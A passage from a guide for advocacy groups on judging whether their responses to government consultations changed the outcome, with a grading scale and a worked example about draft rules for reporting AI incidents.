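The third step needs tact, because a polite official will say yes if the group asks whether its submission was useful. It is better to ask what was most useful in the replies on clause 4 and see whether the official mentions the group's point unprompted. A mention in the published response is weaker evidence than it looks, since Love found that US agencies regularly cite comments they reject. In Britain, a group can also request internal summaries under freedom of information law. Departments normally have 20 working days to answer and may withhold material about how they formed a policy. Such a request can annoy the official whose help the group wants, so the group should ask informally first.

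For the fourth step, a simple scale is enough:

- **0:** Officials did not adopt the request.
- **1:** The final text fully or partly matches the request, but something else explains this at least as well.
- **2:** An official confirms that the submission helped, or the text contains a distinctive detail from it.
- **3:** An official confirms it, the text contains the detail, and nobody else had made the point.

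Suppose a group spends 40 hours on a submission about a regulator's draft rules for reporting AI incidents. It makes five requests, and a year later it fills in this table. The last column is its estimate of the chance that the submission changed the outcome.

| Request | Final rules | What the group found out | Grade | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count incidents during internal testing | Added, almost in the group's words | Nobody else asked, and an official confirms the source | 3 | 50% |
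| Require a first notice within 72 hours, not ten days | Five days | Eleven others wanted a shorter deadline | 1 | 5% |
| Keep the protection for staff who report incidents | Kept | Two companies wanted it removed, and an official says that the group's reply helped | 2 | 15% |
| Publish a yearly summary of incidents | Added | The minister had promised this before the consultation opened | 1 | 0% |
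| License the training of frontier models | Not adopted | The regulator has no power to do this | 0 | 0% |

Four of the five requests have some match in the final rules, so a group could report a success rate of 80% to impress its donors. But by its own estimates, the expected number of changes its submission caused is 0.7, with most of that from one request. Even the request graded 3 has only a 50% chance of having caused the change, because the regulator's lawyers might have spotted the gap in the definition before the rules took effect.

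The yearly summary would have looked like a clear success if the group had not found the minister's earlier promise. The licensing request was a mistake the group could have avoided by spending an hour checking the regulator's powers.

In this case the group should write to the regulator again, but differently. It could send two pages on gaps in definitions and on clauses that companies want to remove, drop anything the minister has already promised, and take the licensing proposal to legislators instead. That might take 15 hours rather than 40, and the group would lose very little.

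One submission is too small a sample to show whether a group is good at this. After five or six, the group can add up the guesses in its log and compare the total with its estimates in hindsight. If it expected to make the difference three times but finds no grades of 2 or 3, its guesses were far too high. It should then answer only the consultations that would still be worth the hours at a much lower chance of success.
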